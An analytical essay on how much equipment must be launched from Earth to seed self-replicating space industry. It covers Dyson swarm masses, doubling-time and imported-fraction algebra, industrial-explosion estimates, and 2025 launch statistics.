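# How much must be launched from Earth before space industry can grow by itself

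## The seed-mass question and the terms it uses

For decades engineers have proposed that industry in space could largely build itself. Rockets would carry a first set of machines to the Moon, an asteroid or Mercury. Those machines would dig up local rock, refine it with solar power and make more machines, which would then do the same. Writers call this process bootstrapping and the first set of machines the seed. The seed mass is the mass of equipment that must arrive at the site from Earth before industry there can grow mainly from local material. Formal and informal estimates range from 12 tonnes to about a million tonnes, and many plans for very large structures in space give no figure.

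The structure that comes up most often in writing about advanced AI is the Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The physicist Freeman Dyson described the idea in 1960. The collectors have to orbit independently because a solid shell, which popular accounts sometimes show, would be mechanically and gravitationally unstable (*The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop*, 2026). *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) presents the plan that most later writers start from, which turns about half of the planet Mercury, or 1.65 × 10²³ kg, into reflectors. By comparison, all the spacecraft that rockets carried in 2025 weighed 2,712,023 kg, according to BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches 2025 Year in Review*.

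Launching this mass at the 2025 rate would take about 6 × 10¹⁶ years. Even at 10 million tonnes a year, about 3,700 times the 2025 rate, it would take about 1.65 × 10¹³ years, more than a thousand times the age of the universe.

A swarm could weigh much less than half of Mercury. Sunlight pushes on a collector, and for anything lighter than about 0.8 grams per square metre the push would overcome the Sun's gravity. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) uses that limit to derive a minimum of roughly 2 × 10²⁰ kg for a swarm that encloses the Sun at Earth's distance. Dyson's original version was much heavier, with about the mass of Jupiter.

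| Swarm | Mass | Years at the 2025 launch rate | Years at 10 million tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest possible, at Earth's distance | 2 × 10²⁰ kg | 7 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Half of Mercury | 1.65 × 10²³ kg | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 1.65 × 10¹³ |
| Mass of Jupiter | 1.9 × 10²⁷ kg | 7 × 10²⁰ | 1.9 × 10¹⁷ |

Moving the lightest film inward to Mercury's distance would cut the swarm's mass to about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ kg, but launching that much at 10 million tonnes a year would still take 3.4 billion years. Launching a complete swarm from Earth is therefore not feasible. Every plan for one depends on bootstrapping, and the open question is how heavy the seed has to be.

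### Getting equipment to the site

A spacecraft leaving a planet or moon must climb out of its gravity well, whose depth is the energy it takes to get one kilogram away for good. That is about 63 megajoules for Earth, about nine for Mercury (the figure Armstrong and Sandberg use), and about three for the Moon. Sending rock around the solar system from the Moon or Mercury therefore takes much less energy than sending the same mass from Earth, which is the basic physical reason for wanting factories there. Material still needs a rocket to leave Earth, but a mass driver could launch it from a body without air, using an electromagnetic track instead of rocket propellant to throw it off the surface.

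Rocket engineers usually measure a trip by its delta-v, the total change of speed a spacecraft must make to get from one place to another. Getting from the ground to low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 km in altitude where most launched mass goes, takes about 9.4 km per second, including losses to air drag and gravity. A soft landing on the Moon from there takes about 6 km per second more. The propellant needed rises exponentially with delta-v because a rocket must accelerate both its cargo and the propellant it will burn later, so each further leg of the trip multiplies the starting mass.

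BryceTech's 2.7 million kg is upmass, the mass of spacecraft and cargo put into orbit, without the rocket or its propellant. It includes estimates for spacecraft whose mass is unpublished and is not adjusted for craft that failed. Seed mass is always delivered mass, the part of the upmass that arrives as working equipment at the Moon, an asteroid or Mercury. Delivered mass is a good deal smaller than upmass, so launch statistics can mislead. For a site near the lunar poles, Metzger (2016), in *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity*, puts the ratio at about four tonnes in low Earth orbit for every tonne landed. At that ratio, twelve tonnes of machinery on the Moon would take about 48 tonnes in orbit.

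### How a seed grows

The doubling time of an off-world industry is the time its mass takes to double. Repeated doubling makes the starting mass matter less. To exceed half the mass of Mercury, a 12-tonne seed would have to double 64 times, while a million-tonne seed would have to double 48 times. The second seed is more than 80,000 times heavier but needs only 16 fewer doublings. This saves 16 months if the industry doubles every month. A heavy seed is much more attractive if the industry doubles every five years, because it then saves 80 years.

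All this assumes that the factory can copy everything in it, which is a large assumption. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) defines full closure as the ability to reproduce every part of the system in space, so that nothing further has to come from Earth. The closure percentage is the share of a new factory's mass that the existing factory can make locally, and the rest is the imported fraction.

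The standard example is a lunar factory sketched in a 1980 NASA summer study. The factory would have a mass of 100 tonnes and 80% closure, so each copy would need 20 tonnes from Earth. After ten doublings there would be 1,024 factories, and the copies would have required more than 20,000 tonnes of imports, about 200 times the mass of the original seed.

Percentages by mass also don't show which parts the industry can't make for itself. The last few percent tend to be electronics and computer chips, which weigh little but take heavy, complicated equipment to make. For this reason, Metzger and colleagues consider nearly full closure "vastly easier" than full closure. Leaving out the chip plant makes the seed lighter, but the industry must then import chips for as long as it grows.

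The studies differ on where the seed ends and later supply begins. The 12 tonnes at the bottom of the range is the total that Metzger and colleagues would land over about 20 years, up to the "ignition" point, after which the industry sustains and expands itself. The 100 tonnes in the 1980 study is the mass of a single factory, before any later imports. Comparing the two figures directly makes the newer design look better than it is.

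### Why advanced AI brings the question up

Labour used to be the obvious obstacle. In the 1980s the physicist Gerard O'Neill, who promoted orbiting colonies, estimated that one would need more than 10,000 people doing the manufacturing to pay for itself, and those people would need food, air and housing. Robots that can do the work remove most of that burden. The remaining problems still matter, even if AI also designs the machines and runs the site.

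The most direct criticism of that temptation is *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, an essay published in July 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. It quotes Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress and expects that a large population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop "truly sci-fi technologies", such as molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light, "a year or two into this process". Epoch AI also lists Dyson swarms among the things that people in these debates expect within a few years of automated AI research.

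Epoch AI splits the argument into two claims. The first is that AI systems would far surpass human experts soon after taking over AI research, which Epoch AI finds quite plausible. The second is that enough of these systems could build more or less anything in a couple of years. The second claim holds only if a shortage of very good workers is the main thing slowing technology down. That must depend on the technology, since a nuclear weapon is presumably harder to develop than an axe, but hardly anyone works out how hard a Dyson swarm would be. Growth forecasts do not settle the question either, because a hundredfold rise in world output would not show whether humans had spread to other stars.

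The essay's remedy is to make a kind of engineering estimate by defining one technology concretely, stating what the AI can do, and then working out the time or resources needed. Epoch AI knows of only one public example with explicit AI assumptions, Damon Binder's design for a solar power system that an economy rich in robot labour could double within weeks. It also cites older successes of the general method, such as Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 calculation that liquid fuels could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel, made 41 years before a rocket reached space. Epoch AI concedes that it chose its examples to make the point and that a full list of failed attempts might look much worse.

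Seed mass suits this treatment well because it is a definite quantity that can be compared with what rockets can lift. It also exposes a gap in the "year or two" claim, which covers developing technologies but not building one out of a large part of a planet. Better designers could make a seed lighter, raise its closure and improve the rockets, perhaps by a lot, but they would still have to launch a certain number of tonnes on rockets that somebody has built.

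The size of the seed also matters politically. A company could plausibly send a few tens of tonnes to the Moon, but sending a million tonnes would take a launch industry too large for other governments to overlook. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes space governance as neglected and argues that very rapid AI progress would make widespread space settlement a fairly near-term concern. It suggests, among other things, agreements that take effect only when some condition is met, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. With a small seed and fast growth, that trigger could come rather late, because an economy 1% the size of Earth's would match it in fewer than seven doublings if Earth's didn't grow.

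### Three positions

The most optimistic view is that a small seed is enough and launch capacity hardly matters. Metzger and colleagues present it most clearly. In their model, the first machines on the Moon make cruder ones from local material, and each later generation improves on the last until the industry can make everything it needs. At Metzger's ratio of four to one, this would take 48 tonnes in low Earth orbit, less than 2% of the 2025 upmass. Metzger and colleagues call their assessment very rough and leave out the cost of developing the technology. Armstrong and Sandberg lean the same way but give no seed mass. Their disassembly of Mercury begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface, and they do not say what the equipment to make the panels would weigh.

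The second position is that imports keep launch decisive for a long time, however small the seed was. Some of the best support for it comes from the same paper by Metzger and colleagues. They warn that incomplete closure leads to very high launch masses later on, and that within a few decades the computer chips alone would become too expensive to send. Having raw material on site also does not guarantee the ability to manufacture with it. *Physical AI* (2026), which deals with AI that senses and acts in the physical world, notes that a remote facility may have months of work scheduled and still depend on Earth for one critical component.

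How much the imported fraction matters depends on the goal. For an off-world industry of a million tonnes, importing 1% means delivering about 10,000 tonnes, which is a lot but imaginable. For a full Dyson swarm built from half of Mercury, 1% is 1.65 × 10²¹ kg, which would take 165 billion years to deliver at 10 million tonnes a year. The swarm therefore needs an imported fraction of practically zero for nearly all of its growth. The dispute is over how soon an off-world industry could reach that point, and whether the imports that take longest to replace are light, like chips, or heavy.

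The third position is that industry should grow on Earth first and send a large seed later. Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on the consequences of advanced AI, gives the economic reasoning in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. He compares human energy use of about 10¹³ watts with the some 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight that reach the top of the atmosphere. Harvesting 5 or 10% of that sunlight would come close to what Earth can sustain. That is a thousand or two thousand times present use, so a machine economy could double its energy use ten or eleven times before waste heat forced it to expand beyond Earth. Beyond Earth there is roughly two billion times as much solar energy and room to shed heat. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that the amount of physical labour available on Earth could eventually double in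 days or weeks, in which case the wait would be short.

Shulman does not discuss seed mass, but the argument implies that an economy a thousand times larger could afford to send whole chip plants and refineries. That seed would have nearly complete closure from the first day, so it would not need to start with crude machines and slowly build better ones. Rocket production would have to grow with the rest of the economy, since the rockets of 2026 fall far short of launching a million-tonne seed. Meanwhile, a small seed sent early would already be doubling. If it doubled about as fast as industry on Earth, waiting would lose that head start. If it doubled much more slowly, because it lacked parts and was far from any supplier, the large seed sent later could overtake it.

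## How doubling time and imported parts determine the seed mass

Simple algebra relates the doubling time and the imported fraction to the mass that rockets have to deliver. The derivation adds terms for deliveries, imported parts and wear to the mathematics of compound interest, and does not come from a published study. The worked figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

### Growth with full closure

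Suppose that an industry can copy everything in it and puts all its output into growth. If its mass starts at M₀ and doubles every T years, then after t years it is

M(t) = M₀ × 2^(t/T)

and reaching a target takes log₂(target/M₀) doublings. Half of Mercury is 1.65 × 10²⁰ tonnes. A 100-tonne seed gets there in about 60.5 doublings and a million-tonne seed in about 47.2. Making the seed 10,000 times heavier saves 13.3 doublings, and it saves the same 13.3 whatever the target.

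Doubling time matters far more than this. Starting from 100 tonnes, 60.5 doublings take about 60 years at one a year, 121 years at one every two years, and a little over two years at one a fortnight. If the machines needed two years per doubling instead of one, keeping to the original 60 years would require a seed of about 130 billion tonnes.

The seed mass matters more when the target mass is smaller. Growing from 100 tonnes to a million takes 13.3 doublings. Starting with 1,000 tonnes reduces that to about 10, which shortens the wait by a quarter.

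### Adding a stream of deliveries

Rockets would presumably keep flying after the seed had landed. Call the yearly deliveries L, in tonnes, and write the growth rate as g = ln 2/T, or about 0.693/T. Each year the industry gains what it makes, gM, plus what arrives:

dM/dt = gM + L

The solution is

M(t) = (M₀ + L/g)e^(gt) − L/g

Without deliveries, a seed of mass M₀ growing at a yearly rate g would reach M₀e^(gt) after t years. In the long run, endless deliveries of L tonnes a year have the same effect as making the original seed heavier by L/g, or 1.44 × L × the doubling time in years. Deliveries of 1,000 tonnes a year are therefore equivalent to adding about 1,440 tonnes to the seed if the industry doubles every year, 7,200 tonnes if it doubles every five years, and only 55 tonnes if it doubles every two weeks.

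Most of that value comes from the first few deliveries, because later ones have less time to multiply. If the stream stops after one doubling time, it provides half the value of a stream that continues indefinitely, and if it stops after three, it provides seven eighths. With full closure and a one-year doubling time, a launch programme could end after three or four years with little effect on the industry's later size.

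Local output, gM, exceeds deliveries, L, once the industry's mass passes L/g. A site that starts with nothing and lives on deliveries reaches this point after exactly one doubling time, T. By then rockets have landed L × T tonnes, or 1,000 tonnes in the yearly case. If the seed mass is defined as the mass that must arrive before local material supplies most of the growth, it therefore depends partly on the delivery rate.

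### Adding imported parts

Now let v be the imported fraction. To grow at its full rate the industry needs vgM tonnes of parts from Earth every year, and that requirement doubles whenever the industry does. Exponential growth can last only while deliveries cover it. Assuming that every delivered tonne consists of the parts in shortest supply, the limit comes at

M = L/(vg)

Beyond that size each delivered tonne permits 1/v tonnes of new industry, so growth becomes linear, at L/v tonnes a year. For 1,000 delivered tonnes a year and a one-year doubling time:

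| Imported fraction | Exponential growth ends near | Growth after that |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7,200 tonnes | 5,000 tonnes a year |
| 4% | 36,000 tonnes | 25,000 tonnes a year |
| 0.1% | 1.4 million tonnes | 1 million tonnes a year |

A 100-tonne seed would hit the 20% limit in a little over six years and the 0.1% limit in about fourteen.

The doubling time affects the limit but not the rate of linear growth that follows. Suppose better machines cut the doubling time from a year to two weeks and the imported fraction stays at 20%. The same 100-tonne seed then reaches its limit in about three weeks, at a mass of only 280 tonnes, and afterwards grows by 5,000 tonnes a year, as before. For very capable AI to produce very fast growth in space, it would therefore have to raise closure or launch capacity as well as run the site well.

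A heavy seed does not help by itself either. With 20% imports and 1,000 tonnes of deliveries a year, a million-tonne industry would already be far past its limit. It would grow by half a percent in its first year and by a smaller percentage each year after that. The extra mass helps only if it consists of equipment that lowers the imported fraction.

Whether to send such equipment is a fairly simple trade. Suppose that extra plant with a mass of C tonnes would cut the imported fraction from v₁ to v₂. Growing to a final mass M then saves roughly (v₁ − v₂)M tonnes of later imports, so the plant is worth its launch mass when

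C < (v₁ − v₂)M

A 10,000-tonne set of chip plants that cut imports from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the total mass launched only if the industry grew beyond about 1.1 million tonnes. This estimate somewhat overstates the case for the plants, because ordinary machinery sent at the start instead would have multiplied in the meantime, but it shows why no single seed mass suits every purpose. An outpost that makes propellant can import its electronics indefinitely, while a Dyson swarm is large enough to justify almost any plant that replaces imported parts.

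The industry could also learn to make more of its own parts as it grows. If deliveries stay constant, the imported fraction has to halve in every doubling time to keep growth exponential. Going from 20% to 0.1% takes 7.6 halvings, so an industry that doubled yearly would have less than eight years to learn to make nearly everything it once imported. Metzger and colleagues propose a sequence in which the Moon first receives finished machines, then boxed electronics, then bare chips and finally nothing. If the imported fraction did not fall, deliveries and the launch capacity they need would have to double as often as the off-world industry does.

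For the swarm to grow exponentially to half of Mercury's mass, its imported fraction would have to stay below about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴, or roughly a tenth of a microgram per tonne, even with 10 million tonnes of deliveries a year and a one-year doubling time. The reflectors might need no imports, in which case the limit would apply only to the machinery that makes them. If that machinery were a thousandth of the total mass, it could import a tenth of a milligram per tonne.

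### Adding wear

Machines also wear out. If a fraction w of the industry fails each year, some of its production goes into replacements, and the net growth rate is the gross rate minus w. With full closure, wear slows growth only slightly. An industry that would double in 12 months without wear takes 14 months if it loses 10% of its mass a year.

Imports make wear much more serious, since the replacements contain imported parts too. Once deliveries limit growth, the equation becomes

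dM/dt = L/v − wM

and growth stops altogether at M = L/(vw). With 1,000 delivered tonnes a year and 10% annual wear, the industry can never exceed 50,000 tonnes if it imports 20% of its mass, 250,000 tonnes at 4%, or 10 million tonnes at 0.1%. At that size every delivery goes into spares.

The ceiling depends on how fast the imported parts wear out. A machine's steel frame might last fifty years, but if its chips last five, the ceiling at 20% falls to 25,000 tonnes. Salvaging working chips from broken machines would raise the ceiling again.

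In their model, Metzger and colleagues retire nearly every machine when the next generation is ready, except the solar cells, the humanoid robots and one early generation that keeps working beside its successor. They call this overly conservative and justify it as an allowance for failures that nobody on the Moon could repair. An industry that scrapped everything at each doubling would have to build two tonnes for every tonne it already had, instead of one. The 100-tonne factory in the 1980 NASA study, with its 80% closure, would then need 40 tonnes of imports for its first doubling instead of 20.

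### How fast industry on Earth could copy itself

No one has measured the doubling time of an off-world factory, so the evidence comes from Earth. Physical output there now doubles every few decades, according to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). This rate is a poor guide to what machines can do, because people consume about four fifths of what the economy produces and most investment goes to replacing worn-out equipment. Factories built faster than the workforce grows would also lack staff. The world's stock of robots has grown faster than physical output, but its latest doubling still took six years, according to Forethought.

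A better comparison is between the value of what factories produce and what the factories cost. Forethought puts the output of US manufacturing in 2022 at $2.6 trillion and its physical capital at $5.4 trillion (the note prints billions, evidently by mistake), so the sector takes about two years to produce its own value. Running the factories day and night under skilled AI direction might cut this to a year or less. A second estimate starts from a $100,000 humanoid robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. But today's robot price reflects existing factories whose cost is spread over many years of production. Fast growth would require constantly building new factories, and including their cost raises Forethought's second estimate to roughly a year. Forethought describes this work as rough research, and both methods use dollars, which do not convert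 easily into tonnes. The two-year figure also leaves out the capital in the mines, power stations and railways that manufacturing depends on.

Binder, who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, addresses that omission with input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s, and in 1945 used them to project American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow if it reinvested everything. Binder applies the method to 402 US industries in 2017, with robots and chips replacing human labour, and finds a doubling time of about a year. Construction delays lengthen it, though to well under two years. Electrifying the economy at today's production costs brings it closer to two.

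An economy would not reinvest all of its output. Binder calculates that one which reinvested half would double every 20 months. An industry in space would likewise divert output from growth whenever it exported goods or built collectors that did not power its own factories. The present economy also lacks the robots to grow at full speed from the start. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

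Single industries can copy themselves much faster than the whole economy can. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's series of longer technical posts, gives payback times for separate sectors, meaning the time a sector's capital would take to produce enough to replace itself, including indirect inputs. The payback time is about 19 days for machine shops, 18 for iron and steel, and 29 for machine tools. In the same calculation, which has factories running at emergency levels, the whole economy takes seven months to double, or 17 if it runs on electricity from today's solar panels. A workshop's ability to produce its own weight in weeks therefore doesn't show how fast industry as a whole can grow, because the workshop needs steel, the steelworks needs power, and the power station needs products from both.

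These tables describe a complete economy, with an imported fraction of practically zero and hundreds of specialised industries working at full scale. A seed of a few hundred tonnes could not contain all those industries. A year per doubling is therefore a reasonable benchmark for a mature industry with today's methods, but probably optimistic for a young one in space. A reader responding to Moorhouse's (2026) podcast interview with Binder also cautions that the analyses show explosive growth is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is.

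### A solar power system that doubles in weeks

In Binder's sector figures, energy is the slowest part of the economy to reproduce. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* examines how far engineers could speed it up. The central quantity is the energy payback time, which is how long a power system takes to generate the energy needed to build it. A panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 a day has a payback time of ten days. An economy that relies on such panels can't grow by more than a tenth a day, even if nothing else takes energy to build.

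Today's solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, largely because they have to survive outdoors for 25 years. Binder designs panels to last one year instead. Each is a thin plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre and contains two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal that manufacturers do not yet use at scale in this form. The film rolls out over the ground, and steel staples hold it down. Iron-air batteries supply power at night, storing energy by turning iron ore into metal and releasing it as the iron rusts. Aluminium lines carry the power 1,000 km. Robots do the work, and the design assumes decades of engineering progress but not molecular nanotechnology.

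Building this system takes about 0.90 megajoules per watt of average output, which gives an energy payback time of 10.4 days. Cables and converters account for nearly two thirds of that energy and the panels for a sixth. If every material were made with the thermodynamic minimum of energy, the payback time would fall to 3.4 days.

The factories take energy to build as well, and fast growth makes them expensive. A smelter that runs for thirty years spreads its cost over a vast output, but in an economy growing at rate λ the average piece of equipment is only 1/λ old and has had little time to earn back what it cost. Adding this up over 36 industrial processes turns the 10.4 days into 10.4 + 154λ, with λ measured per day. Since growth cannot exceed one divided by the payback time, the limit satisfies

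λ(10.4 + 154λ) = 1

which gives λ ≈ 0.054 a day and a doubling time of 13 days. Delays in processing materials and building the plants raise that to 16. Across the four versions of the design, with and without storage and long power lines, the result runs from 9 to 23 days.

These numbers rest on plants that exist only as lists of materials. The AI model Claude Opus 4.8 sized the plant for each process, looking for the lightest version that would last a year. The comparison with present industry is fairly reassuring, though. Binder's aluminium smelter recovers its energy in 16 days, against 38 for the US sector, and most of the other large contributors are within a factor of about three of their present-day equivalents. Estimates of the energy needed to make bulk metals are also unlikely to be far off, because the best iron and aluminium works already operate within about a factor of two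 of the thermodynamic minimum.

The bigger uncertainty is outside the power system, because sixteen days is only the limit that energy places on growth, and some other industry may well be slower. *The AI Industrial Explosion* names vehicles, robots and chips as candidates because they need long supply chains that are difficult to analyse from first principles. Binder, commenting as djbinder on an earlier part of the series, doubts that chips would slow growth, since they make up a small share of total capital and a larger chip industry could compensate for slow production. The comment assumes that the research needed to create AI and robot workers is already complete and that these workers need about as much computing as a human brain.

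### What carries over to a vacuum

Freeing a kilogram of iron or aluminium from its oxide takes at least as much energy on the Moon as on Earth, so energy payback limits growth there too. The penalty for young factories applies to any industry that grows quickly.

A solar collector in constant sunlight at Earth's distance from the Sun receives about 1,360 watts per square metre, while a good site on Earth receives about 200 averaged over day and night. In space, the film could also do without its staples and moisture barriers, which together account for about 33% of the energy used to make the panel. These advantages shorten the doubling time less than might be expected, because panels are a minor part of the total. The version of Binder's system with no storage or long power lines, which is the closest to a factory in orbit, has an energy payback time of only 1.7 days, but it still takes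 about nine days to double because its factories have to double too.

Much of the rest would need a new design. About two thirds of the panel's mass is plastic, which on Earth comes from oil and gas and on the Moon would have to come from carbon in polar ice. Iron-air batteries need air, which the Moon lacks. Away from a few high points near the poles, a lunar night lasts about two weeks, roughly thirty times as long as a night on Earth. Scaling up storage to match would add about 60 days to the payback time. Radiators would have to replace coolers that blow air over hot equipment.

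The size of the equipment is at least as large a problem for a small seed. One of Binder's aluminium smelting cells produces about 810 tonnes of metal a year, and its listed materials add up to about 200 tonnes, twice the mass of the complete 1980 NASA factory. Without the concrete foundation, the total is still about 115 tonnes for a single machine in one of 36 processes. Binder chose the design to grow fast on a planet that already has industry, but low mass is the first requirement for a seed. Smaller cells are possible, but they lose more heat per tonne of metal produced.

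Short-lived equipment is risky for an industry that depends on imports. If the industry doubles every 16 days, it hardly matters that its equipment fails after about a year, because by then the industry would be millions of times larger. But if a shortage of parts from Earth stopped that growth, the industry would have to replace all its equipment about once a year just to stay the same size. With 1,000 tonnes delivered a year and an imported fraction of 1%, it could maintain at most about 100,000 tonnes of equipment. If the equipment lasted ten years, the industry could maintain ten times as much.

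### Plants and animals

Living things copy themselves faster than any of these designs. The fastest algae double in a couple of hours. Duckweed, a small floating plant, can double in a day or two, and a commenter on Forethought's note cites it as evidence that solar collectors need not take a year to generate the energy used to make them. Forethought prefers to use animals with brains as the comparison, because something able to rebuild a whole economy would need complicated behaviour. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Forethought bases its estimate on these two cases, concluding that physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks.

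These examples prove that matter can organise itself into complicated copies very quickly. Epoch AI considers them weak evidence on their own, because nobody knows whether the analogy holds and the choice of organism is arbitrary. *The AI Industrial Explosion* also points out that algae cannot generate electricity or move energy over long distances. Machines built at the molecular scale might do better, but if they stored power overnight and sent it across a country, they would face the same costs as Binder's grid and still take weeks to double. Only an economy that did everything locally might double in several days.

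Closure is an even larger difference. A rat population doubles in six weeks because other organisms have already made its food, and by the accounting used for factories its imported fraction is close to 100%. Duckweed needs much less help, but it still depends on water with dissolved nutrients and an atmosphere that supplies its carbon. Metzger and colleagues similarly write that species depend on "a highly networked ecology" of other species, which a seed on the Moon would lack. Biology may therefore be a guide to the doubling time of a mature industry surrounded by suppliers of refined material, but it gives little support for such speed at the start.

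### Musk's forecast for the Moon and Mars

Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, expects industry on the Moon and Mars to double every year or faster until it reaches natural limits. He made the forecast on X, and Rochefort (2026) reported it on 28 September in *Jusqu'à ce que l'on atteigne les limites naturelles*. Calculations from input-output tables give a doubling time of about a year for a fully automated economy on Earth, so that figure is not outlandish for a mature industry. However, Musk's record on dates is poor. TRT World notes that he predicted in 2017 that SpaceX would fly private citizens around the Moon the following year.

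A doubling time also doesn't determine how much must be launched. At Musk's rate, the industry would take about 13 years to grow from 100 tonnes to a million. If it still imported 20% of its mass, the last doubling alone would require 100,000 tonnes of parts from Earth, about 37 times the mass that all the world's rockets put into orbit in 2025.

Launch opportunities to the Moon come every ten days, against every 26 months for Mars. Musk cited this difference to explain SpaceX's turn towards the Moon in a February 2026 post quoted by The Space Review. An industry that doubles yearly grows about 4.5-fold in 26 months. If 20% of the added mass is imported, each fleet to Mars would have to carry parts weighing 70% as much as everything already there. On the Moon, a shipment every ten days would need to be only about 0.4% of the industry's mass.

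## How much mass is launched from Earth today

Rockets put about 2,700 tonnes of spacecraft into orbit in 2025, five times as much as in 2020. Most of that mass was SpaceX's own internet satellites. A seed and the imported parts that follow it would need room on these rockets, which now carry mostly those satellites, or on new ones.

### Two counts of the same year

BryceTech's total for 2025 is 2,712,023 kg, the combined launch mass of 4,544 spacecraft. In *Satellite statistics*, on Jonathan's Space Pages, the astronomer Jonathan McDowell puts the year's payload at 3,194.0 tonnes, 18% more. His figure for the United States alone happens to be 2,712.0 tonnes, so it is easy to confuse with BryceTech's total.

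Much of the gap probably comes from Starship, the very large rocket SpaceX is developing. McDowell counts three Starship tests in 2025 that came close to orbit, according to Aviation Week's *SpaceOps* (2026). BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches 2024 Year in Review* left Starship out because all its flights that year were suborbital. BryceTech presumably left it out again in 2025, since its count of 325 launches is four lower than McDowell's. McDowell's tonnage includes Space Shuttle orbiters, which were vehicles and not cargo. If he treats Starship's upper stage the same way, three of them at about 160 tonnes each would account for the whole difference of 482 tonnes. That is a plausible mass for a nearly empty stage, but this explanation is only an inference. McDowell's figures also vary. Aviation Week takes 2,921 tons for the United States from his annual analysis, about 200 more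 than his table shows.

SpaceX's own figures support the lower total. In its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, SpaceX reported delivering 2,213 tonnes to orbit in 2025, according to the newsletter Charting the Rubicon. BryceTech's estimate for SpaceX is 2,225 tonnes, less than 1% higher. The gap is larger for 2024, when SpaceX reported 1,700 tonnes and BryceTech estimated 1,860.

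World totals for 2024 also differ. The Space Foundation counted 1.9 million kg (SatNews, 2025), BryceTech counted 2.17 million kg, and an older copy of the table on Jonathan's Space Pages lists 2.54 million kg. The highest figure is a third above the lowest, but this spread is far smaller than the range of seed estimates.

BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches Q1 2026* reports 647,412 kg launched from January to March 2026, and BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches* (2026) reports 732,519 kg from April to June. The total for the half-year is 1,380 tonnes, 6.5% more than in the first half of 2025. McDowell's running total was 2,120.6 tonnes in late September. At its first-half pace, BryceTech's count would have reached about 2,040 tonnes by then, only about 4% less, even though SpaceX had flown two more suborbital Starship tests. Either McDowell classed those flights differently,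 or Starship does not fully explain the gap between the two counts in 2025.

### Growth since 2016

BryceTech's *Smallsats by the Numbers 2026* gives the number of satellites of up to 1,200 kg launched in each year of the past decade, their average mass and their share of all upmass. Multiplying the number by the average mass and dividing by the share gives the total upmass for that year. In 2020, for example, 1,219 small satellites averaging 208 kg made up 46% of upmass, so the total was about 551 tonnes. The ten yearly totals add up to about 10,190 tonnes, close to the 10,187 tonnes that BryceTech reports for the decade.

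The same source gives the share of broadband constellations, the large fleets of satellites in low Earth orbit that provide internet access. These are SpaceX's Starlink, OneWeb, Amazon LEO, and China's Qianfan and Guowang.

| Year | Total upmass (tonnes) | Broadband constellations | Everything else (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 350 | 0% | 350 |
| 2019 | 405 | 8% | 370 |
| 2020 | 550 | 40% | 330 |
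| 2021 | 730 | 41% | 430 |
| 2022 | 1,030 | 51% | 500 |
| 2023 | 1,490 | 71% | 430 |
| 2024 | 2,170 | 74% | 560 |
| 2025 | 2,710 | 79% | 570 |

The total grew 4.9-fold from 2020 to 2025, doubling every 2.2 years on average. The Space Foundation's figures give nearly the same rate. They rise from an estimated 973,000 kg in 2022 (The Space Report, *Per Nation Mass Share of an Estimated 973,000 KG, 2022*) to 1.9 million kg in 2024, a doubling in just over two years.

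The doubling time depends heavily on the years chosen, though. Upmass hardly grew between 2016 and 2019, so the doubling time over the full nine years is about three years. Upmass grew by 25% in 2025, which also corresponds to a doubling time of about three years. If the 6.5% growth of early 2026 continued, the next doubling would take 11 years. BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches Q2 2026* cautions against reading much into a few months, because quarterly totals now depend more on the schedules of a handful of constellations than on general demand.

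Outside the broadband constellations, launched mass has grown slowly. Everything else, including space station supplies, military satellites, telescopes and lunar landers, went from about 370 tonnes in 2019 to 570 in 2025, a rate that doubles the mass about every ten years. The rapid growth of the total therefore mostly reflects the broadband business and is little evidence of demand for other cargo.

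### How much of it is Starlink

SpaceX carried 82% of the world's upmass in 2025. The figures above don't list Starlink's mass separately, but they imply that it made up between about 60% and 79% of world upmass. Broadband constellations accounted for about 2,140 tonnes. All the other launch companies together lifted only 487 tonnes, so SpaceX must have launched at least 1,650 tonnes of broadband satellites, and nearly all of those were presumably Starlinks. For 2024, the European industry association Eurospace counted around 1,500 tons of Starlink satellites, about 69% of BryceTech's total, according to ESA's *Eurospace publishes the 2025 update of its facts & figures statistical series* (2025).

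Starlink accounted for 122 of SpaceX's 165 launches in 2025, according to trackers cited in Via Satellite's *BryceTech Report Shows SpaceX Accounted for 50% of Launches in 2025*. The other 43 launches served everyone else, including astronauts and the US military.

In principle, SpaceX could load some of those 122 rockets with mining machines. Upmass measures what people chose to launch, and a government determined to send a seed could buy capacity that Starlink now uses. It would have to pay well, because SpaceX would lose the income from the satellites it displaced. Charting the Rubicon calculates from the S-1 that SpaceX's connectivity business, which is mainly Starlink, had an operating margin of 63% in 2025 before interest, tax, depreciation and similar items, compared with 16% for the space segment that sells launches.

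Without such a purchase, a seed has to share the 570 tonnes of other traffic, and that traffic already has owners.

### Other heavy launchers

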